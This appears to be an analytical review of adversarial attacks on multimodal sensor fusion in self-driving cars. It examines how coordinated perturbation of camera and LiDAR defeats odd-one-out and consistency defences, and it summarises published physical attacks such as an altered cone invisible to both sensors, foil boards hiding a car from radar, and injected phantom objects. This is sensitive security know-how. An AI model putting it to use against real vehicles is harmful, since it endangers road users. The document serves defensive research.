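Suppose a camera, a LiDAR and a microphone produce embeddings in a shared coordinate system, where (1, 0, 0) means a truck, (0, 1, 0) an empty road and (0, 0, 1) a pedestrian. A truck is ahead, and the attacker controls the camera and the LiDAR but not the microphone. A coordinated perturbation makes both attacked streams support the same false content, while an uncoordinated one makes them contradict each other as well as the microphone. Each consistency score in the table is a modality's average cosine similarity to the other two.

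| | Camera | LiDAR | Microphone | Coordinate-wise median | Consistency scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Uncoordinated | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

In the coordinated case, the median, the geometric median and a vote all return the attacker's false result, an empty road. The microphone has the lowest score, so a fusion layer that drops the lowest scorer discards the only clean stream. An odd-one-out network that compares content receives three embeddings that resemble a training example in which the road really was empty and the microphone was under attack, so it should output "microphone", probably with high confidence.

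When two of the three streams are perturbed without coordination, no two streams agree. A vote ends in a three-way tie, and a softmax over three equal scores gives each modality a third of the weight, which is ordinary averaging. The odd-one-out network has four possible answers, all of them wrong. If the camera and LiDAR are perturbed, "none" misses both, "camera" and "LiDAR" each miss one, and the fourth answer names the unperturbed stream. Yang and colleagues' training loss includes no examples of this kind, so it doesn't determine which answer the network will give.

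Controlling a second stream also makes it much easier for an attacker to make the clean stream look like the odd one out. An attacker who controls both the camera and the LiDAR can influence all three pairwise similarities. The microphone gets the lowest consistency score whenever the two false streams resemble each other more than either resembles the microphone stream.

Adding clean modalities changes the result. Suppose the similarity is 0.9 between any two clean streams, 1.0 between the two attacked streams, and 0.2 between a clean stream and an attacked one. With six modalities, each clean stream scores 0.62 and each attacked one 0.36, so the scores identify the attacked pair. With five, the scores are 0.55 and 0.40. With four, they are 0.43 and 0.47, so the attacked streams score higher even though there are as many clean streams as attacked ones. Real sensors never agree perfectly,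 but an attacker may be able to make two false streams agree more closely than real ones do. This fits the general limit that correcting s corrupted streams requires k > 2s.

A consistency check can be worse than no defence when two streams are attacked together. Suppose each modality outputs a probability of "truck", the attacked camera and LiDAR both give 0.3, and the microphone gives 0.95. The plain average is 0.52, just enough to detect the truck. If the fusion layer excludes the microphone as the odd one out, the average falls to 0.3, so the system misses the truck and the car keeps driving.

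### Every expert reads an attacked stream

Even with better detection, the fusion layer of Yang and colleagues also couldn't exclude two attacked modalities at once. With three modalities, it has four fusion experts, and each leaves out at most one modality. If an attacker controls the camera and the LiDAR, the expert that leaves out the camera still uses the LiDAR, the expert that leaves out the LiDAR still uses the camera, and the other two use both. Every expert therefore uses attacked data, so no choice of weights can keep it out of the result.

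This is true whether or not the attacker coordinates the two streams, but coordination affects which expert gets the weight. If the attack is coordinated, most of the weight should go to the expert that ignores the microphone and so uses only attacked data. If it is uncoordinated, the network may assign some odd-one-out probability to each of the camera and the LiDAR, and then most of the weight goes to experts that combine one attacked stream with the microphone.

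The experts may still resist part of the attack, as they did on CMU-MOSI even without detection. But Yang and colleagues trained and attacked their defence with only one modality perturbed at a time, so their accuracies don't measure how robust it would be if two were perturbed.

### One expert for every subset

The direct extension is to add an expert for every set of modalities that the network might have to exclude. To handle up to s corrupted streams out of k, it needs

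N = C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, s)

experts, where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j modalities from k. For three modalities and up to two corrupted streams, this is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. For six modalities, it is 1 + 6 + 15 = 22.

The odd-one-out network then needs N outputs too, one for each set S of suspects, including the empty set. Its loss for one sample becomes

−Σ log o(z_S*, z₋S)_S, summed over every set S with at most s members,

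where z_S* stands for the attacked embeddings and z₋S for the clean ones. Training gets more expensive because every non-empty set needs its own attack before each update. The table assumes ten steps of PGD per attack, each with one forward and one backward pass. A single backward pass yields the gradients for both streams of a pair, so attacking a pair takes about as many passes as attacking one stream.

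| Modalities | Experts, one corrupted stream | Experts, up to two | Attack passes per update, one corrupted stream | Attack passes, up to two | Clean majority with two corrupted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 30 | 60 | No |
| 4 | 5 | 11 | 40 | 100 | No |
| 5 | 6 | 16 | 50 | 150 | Yes |
| 6 | 7 | 22 | 60 | 210 | Yes |

A single fusion network that accepts any subset of modalities could replace most of the extra experts. The brain-scan network of Tong and colleagues, for example, handles all 15 combinations of four scan types. With such a network, the detector would need only k separate outputs, one for each modality, giving the probability that it is corrupted. The training data would still have to cover attacks on pairs.

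Extra experts don't help the network identify which streams were perturbed. The same three embeddings can result from an attack on the microphone when the road is empty, or from a coordinated attack on the camera and LiDAR when there is a truck. The extended loss counts each of these attacks once per sample. If the embeddings are indistinguishable and the two scenes are equally common, the best possible detector assigns each explanation a probability of 50%. Half of the weight then goes to an expert that uses only the camera and LiDAR, and the other half to one that uses only the microphone.

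The original network would have confidently identified the microphone as the corrupted stream, and it would have been right whenever the attacker had tampered with the microphone alone. Training for attacks on two streams can therefore weaken the protection against attacks on one. If the designer trained with more realistic proportions, for example with attacks on that pair a hundred times rarer than attacks on the microphone, the detector would identify the microphone as corrupted with 99% confidence. The coordinated attack would then succeed almost as easily as before.

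When two of three modalities are perturbed, a network that correctly excludes both has only one clean stream left. On KITTI, any one modality detects cars almost as well as all three, so excluding two would barely reduce performance, and the only difficulty is identifying the clean one. On EPIC-Kitchens, the network would lose more than a third of its accuracy even if it excluded the right two streams.

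If the car can slow down or hand over control, a simpler option is to add a single output for "more than one modality is inconsistent". With three modalities, that makes five outputs instead of seven and needs no new experts. It would suit the uncoordinated case, where all three streams disagree. It wouldn't help with a coordinated pair, which looks like an attack on one stream, unless the car also slows down whenever a single modality disagrees. Slowing down that often would be impractical at the level of single objects, because clean sensors disagree too frequently.

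### Detecting tampering without a majority

A detector that looks for traces of tampering in each stream separately doesn't need most streams to be clean. Suppose it recognises a perturbed stream 90% of the time and wrongly flags a clean one 5% of the time, independently for each stream. If an attack perturbs the camera and LiDAR but not the third stream, the detector flags only the two perturbed streams in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 77%, of cases. A consensus rule fails every time when the two perturbed streams match perfectly. However, the detector would also flag at least one stream in 14% of clean samples.

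What the odd-one-out network learned from its training data is an open question. If it learned to recognise traces of PGD, it would be less useful against a replayed recording but might be more useful against two perturbed streams. Even then, the published version couldn't flag two modalities at once, because it outputs probabilities for mutually exclusive answers. A designer would have to replace these with a separate output for each modality.

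An attacker can also try to remove these traces. How hard that is depends partly on how they compute the perturbations. The simplest approach is to optimise each stream separately towards the same wrong label, so that one perturbation makes a camera classifier output "empty road" and the other makes a LiDAR classifier do the same. The two attacked embeddings then agree on the label but may agree on little else. The camera embedding might still contain evidence of a shadow under the truck, while the LiDAR embedding might place the edge of the road where no camera image would. A detector trained on many genuine pairs could flag this mismatch.

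An attacker who optimises both streams jointly can include the detector in the optimisation. As in an attack on one stream, the aim is to make the network answer wrongly and the detector give the answer the attacker wants, here "none" or "microphone". The detector's gradient indicates how to reduce any mismatch it measures between the two attacked streams. Separately optimised perturbations are therefore easier to catch, and a defence's detection rate on them shouldn't be assumed to hold for joint attacks.

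Joint optimisation may fail. The limits on perturbation size may leave no pair that both causes the error and looks natural, and each added condition makes the search harder. A detector might also flag unusually close agreement, since a real camera and LiDAR often disagree. The attacker would then also have to imitate the normal amount of disagreement.

### Sound and picture attacked together

In the experiments below, researchers perturbed two or three streams at once, and all the targets were ordinary fusion models or defences that don't check consistency. The results show how reliably such attacks work when nothing compares the modalities, but they don't measure how well an odd-one-out network or a consistency score would resist them.

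Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, attacked a network that concatenates the embeddings of a video frame and the accompanying sound to recognise events. They tested it on two datasets. MIT-MUSIC has 520 videos of musicians playing one of 11 instruments, and Kinetics-Sounds has about 15,500 ten-second clips of 27 kinds of activity, such as chopping wood or tap dancing. Without an attack, the network's accuracy was 88.5% on MIT-MUSIC and 72.4% on Kinetics-Sounds.

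The table shows percent accuracy under three attacks. FGSM changes the input in a single step along the sign of the gradient, and MIM is a version of PGD that carries momentum from one step to the next.

| Dataset | Attack | Sound attacked | Picture attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-MUSIC | FGSM | 50.0 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| | PGD | 13.5 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| | MIM | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | FGSM | 33.4 | 15.1 | 8.2 |
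| | PGD | 6.2 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| | MIM | 3.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

With the stronger attacks, perturbing the second stream as well makes little difference, because attacking the picture alone already reduces accuracy to less than 2%. It makes more difference with FGSM, but how much more is uncertain because the paper has conflicting figures for the network's MIT-MUSIC accuracy when FGSM attacks the picture alone. Accuracy is 25.0% in one comparison and 45.2% in two others. It is 15.4% in all three when both streams are attacked, so attacking the second stream lowers accuracy by either about 10 points or about 30.

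An attacked modality can still help. On MIT-MUSIC under FGSM, the network with both streams attacked scored 15.4%, while networks that used only the attacked picture or only the attacked sound scored 11.5% and 0%, respectively. On Kinetics-Sounds, however, the combined network scored 8.1%, lower than the 18.7% for the picture alone.

The attacker perturbed both inputs to maximise a single loss, but that loss did not require the picture and the sound to suggest the same wrong instrument. The attacker had no reason to add this requirement against a network that combines features by concatenation.

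When FGSM perturbed both streams, the choice of fusion layer made some difference, but no layer was close to robust. On MIT-MUSIC, accuracy was 15.4% with concatenation, 13.5% with concatenation with learned gates, 4.8% with a gated sum and 3.9% with a plain sum of the two embeddings. Tian and Xu suggest that more interaction between the modalities inside the fusion layer makes it more vulnerable. The test set had only 104 videos, so these percentages correspond to 16, 14, 5 and 4 correct answers.

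Their defence has two parts. A term in the training loss pushes the sound and picture embeddings of the same video apart, by penalising their cosine similarity. The other part is a memory of clean training features. When a possibly attacked feature vector f arrives, the network rebuilds it from a few stored vectors, the columns of a matrix M, by finding the coefficients α that minimise

‖f − Mα‖² + λ‖α‖₁

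and then uses Mα in place of f. The term with λ keeps most coefficients at zero. If the perturbation has pushed f into a region that no clean feature reaches, the rebuilt vector should leave part of that distortion behind.

With both parts, accuracy under FGSM on both streams rose from 15.4% to 42.3% on MIT-MUSIC, or from 16 correct videos to 44, and clean accuracy also rose slightly. Neither part checks whether the sound matches the picture. The memory compares each stream with clean data of its own kind, so it doesn't need a clean majority, which helps when an attacker controls every stream. Tian and Xu compute the sound and picture coefficients separately and don't compare them. Since each stored sound feature comes from the same video as a stored picture feature, a designer could add a consistency check by testing whether the two sets of coefficients pick out the same videos.

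A control experiment makes it harder to explain why the loss term worked. When Tian and Xu trained the network to make the two embeddings more similar instead, accuracy with both streams attacked also rose. It reached 31.7%, compared with 36.5% for pushing the embeddings apart, a difference of five videos out of 104. Pushing them apart had a clearer advantage when only the sound was attacked, with 70.2% accuracy against 52.9%.

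They also tested an earlier defence that trains each class's features to cluster tightly. It looked almost immune to attacks on the sound, with 81.7% accuracy, but only because it relied on the picture. Attacking both streams cut its accuracy to 36.5%, so ignoring a fragile modality protects a network only if the attacker leaves the other one alone.

Tian and Xu conclude by recommending networks that can identify which modality is under attack. Yang and colleagues built such a network the same year, but they designed it for a single attacked modality, with two clean modalities for comparison.

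### One object that hides from several sensors

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, attacked both sensors of a driving system with a single printed object. An object's shape affects both where laser pulses bounce off it and how it looks in an image. The researchers started from a 3D model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and simulated what the camera and the LiDAR would record. They then used gradients to adjust the surface until both detectors missed it. No point could move more than 2 cm along any axis, so the cone looked slightly worn.

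The targets were detectors from Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, two open-source driving systems. Both use separate networks for the camera and the LiDAR and combine the detections with fixed rules. An attack counted as successful only if both networks missed the object, so no rule for combining their detections could recover it. In tests on 100 KITTI scenes per object type, with the object 7 metres ahead, the attack succeeded every time with the cone and a bench, and in 91% to 97% of scenes with a toy car. Random dents of a similar size worked in only 8%, so the optimisation caused nearly all of the effect.

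The physical evidence is good but incomplete. On a real road, a LiDAR detector found a printed cube in 1 of 108 scans and a plain box of the same size in 84 of 99. Cao, Wang and colleagues tested the camera and LiDAR together on a miniature road, using an altered cone at about one seventh of its real size. Both detectors missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, whereas at least one found a normal cone at 19. In a driving simulator, the car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit the normal one.

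The most effective defence tested, a smoothing filter on the sensor data, still left the attack with a 66% success rate. Retraining the camera detector on attacked examples left it at 69%. These defences process each sensor separately, so none of them checks whether the sensors agree. The attacks also weren't adapted to the defences, and an attacker who knew about the smoothing would probably do better.

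A consistency check on the finished detections would have found no conflict, because two detectors that both report an empty road agree. Absence is the easiest false content to coordinate, since a phantom car must have the same position, size and class in every stream, while an object missing from every stream matches automatically. Adding a microphone wouldn't help, because a traffic cone makes no sound. A check on the embeddings might reveal more, because the laser pulses still hit the cone.

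Adding radar doesn't solve the problem if the attacker plans for it. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) hid a parked car from LiDAR, camera and radar at once with two small pieces of cardboard, each covered in metal foil with a colour pattern on it. At the right angle, the smooth foil reflects enough radar waves away from the receiver that the car's echo falls below the detection threshold. The colour pattern disturbs the camera detector, and the boards disturb the LiDAR detector by adding laser reflections at chosen positions and blocking others.

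In the road test, two drones held the boards in place while a car with all three sensors approached a parked car, from 30 metres away to 5. The boards totalled about a quarter of a square metre. Without the boards, each sensor detected the parked car in at least 97% of frames. With them, the LiDAR detected it in 4%, the camera in 7% and the radar in none. At least one sensor detected it in 10% of frames, so the attack succeeded in the other 90%. In 100 KITTI scenes with simulated radar, the attack succeeded in 94%.

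Those success rates are close to what independent failures would produce. On KITTI, the LiDAR missed the car in 98% of scenes, the camera in 97% and the radar in 99%, and the product of the three is 94%. A weaker version of the attack, which used a genetic algorithm to design the boards, achieved miss rates of 67%, 79% and 65%. Their product is 34%, the same as the success rate that Zhu and colleagues measured. The attacker has to fool each sensor separately, so moderate success against each isn't enough for a high overall success rate.

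Zhu and colleagues also attacked six other fusion networks, most of which combine features instead of finished detections. The share of cars detected fell from 100% to 10% or less in every case. These results are weaker evidence about attacks on several streams, because most of the networks depended mainly on one sensor. When the researchers disturbed the sensors one at a time, LiDAR accounted for 81% of the effect on BEVFusion, a camera-LiDAR network, and radar for 99% on RRPN, a camera-radar network. Attacking the dominant sensor alone might have been nearly as effective.

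Retraining the detectors to react less to objects at the positions the attack tends to use lowered its success rate on KITTI from 94% to 50%. This defence again makes each detector harder to fool, but it does not check one sensor against another. The attacker in these tests knew the detectors completely and could choose the road, the weather and the target car.

### Hiding an object or inventing one

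For comparison, Zhu and colleagues tested an earlier attack that places a printed object on the target car's roof and affects only the camera and the LiDAR. The camera detected the car in 1% of scenes, the LiDAR in 51%, and the radar in all of them. The attack never succeeded, even though it corrupted two of the three sensors, because the test counted the car as detected if any one sensor detected it.

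This rule has a drawback when the attacker wants to invent an object. Suppose a car accepts an object if at least m of its k sensors detect it. To create a phantom, an attacker needs to control m sensors. To hide a real object that every sensor would detect, they need k − m + 1. The two numbers always add up to k + 1, so any change of m that makes one attack harder makes the other easier. With three sensors, raising m from 1 to 3 increases the number needed to create a phantom from 1 to 3 and reduces the number needed to hide an object from 3 to 1.

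| Rule | Sensors needed to hide an object | Sensors needed to create a phantom |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor is enough | 3 | 1 |
| Two sensors must agree | 2 | 2 |
| All three must agree | 1 | 3 |

Requiring two sensors to agree corresponds to a majority vote and resists every attack on a single stream, but no attack on two. The right number of sensors to require, m, depends on whether missed objects or false detections are worse. For a car at speed, missing a truck is usually worse than braking for nothing, which favours a low m. A low m also suits ordinary driving, because often only one of two clean sensors detects a real object.

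### A phantom in both camera and LiDAR

The experiment in *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) comes closest to a coordinated perturbation. It is based on an imagined attacker beside the road who projects an infrared pattern for the camera and injects false echoes into the LiDAR, so that both sensors register the same nonexistent object. Khan and Hasan simulated the result by editing 400 KITTI scenes rather than building the equipment. They inserted a picture of a car or pedestrian into the image and a matching cluster of points into the LiDAR scan, 20 to 40 metres ahead.

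An attacker can use the calibration between the two sensors to place the picture, because it maps any point in space to the pixel where that point appears. Khan and Hasan chose a position for the phantom and calculated the matching pixels. They describe their target as an early-fusion system that attaches image features to each LiDAR point and passes the result to PointPillars, a widely used detector. They counted a phantom as accepted if the detector reported the right kind of object at roughly the right place with a confidence above 0.5.

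The detector accepted 342 of the 400 phantoms, or 85.5%. It accepted 176 of the 200 cars, with an average confidence of 0.75, and 166 of the 200 pedestrians, with an average of 0.56. Khan and Hasan interpret this as evidence that false agreement between sensors defeats fusion.

The result doesn't establish that, because they report no control in which only one sensor contains the phantom. PointPillars was originally designed for LiDAR data alone, so a well-made cluster of points might trigger a detection whatever the image shows. If LiDAR points alone also produced a rate of about 85%, the agreement with the camera would have contributed nothing. There is reason to expect a lower rate in a system that relies on both sensors, since most of the fusion detectors that Hallyburton and colleagues tested rejected fake LiDAR cars with no counterpart in the image. But this pipeline might behave differently.

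Two further runs on the same scenes would distinguish between the explanations. One would insert only the points, and the other would insert both parts but place the picture well away from the points. A detector that depends on agreement should accept far fewer phantoms in both runs.

The system under attack also had no separate consistency check. With only two modalities, such a check couldn't be expected to stop a perfect version of this attack, since both streams show the same object in the same place. It could only catch imperfections, such as lighting that doesn't match the scene or points with the wrong density for their distance. A third sensor such as radar would not detect the phantom object, but a majority rule would then exclude the radar.

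Few researchers have studied attacks of this kind. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception of self-driving cars published between 2019 and 2025. Only seven attacked sensor fusion, and the review cites just four that corrupted several sensors in a coordinated way. It also identifies a lack of defences that consider consistency between sensors. Its own demonstration uses a single edited KITTI scene and has no single-sensor control. In that scene, the detector gave a phantom pedestrian a confidence of 0.74 and a real car 0.43.

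Khan and colleagues attribute the scarcity partly to the difficulty of the experiments. The false camera and LiDAR signals must arrive within about 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other, and a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers up to a metre in that time. Car cameras have filters that block most infrared light, so the projector needs much more power, but too much power saturates the sensor and spoils the pattern. The LiDAR signal must be timed precisely to put each point at the right distance. They therefore claim only that the fusion would fail if an attacker could produce these signals.

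The printed cone and the foil-covered boards avoid the timing problem because every sensor observes the same physical object in the same place at the same moment. The attacker also doesn't have to tamper with any sensor's data after it is recorded. The image and the LiDAR scan are both genuine measurements of a real object, so there are no mismatched timestamps or injected signals for a defence to find.
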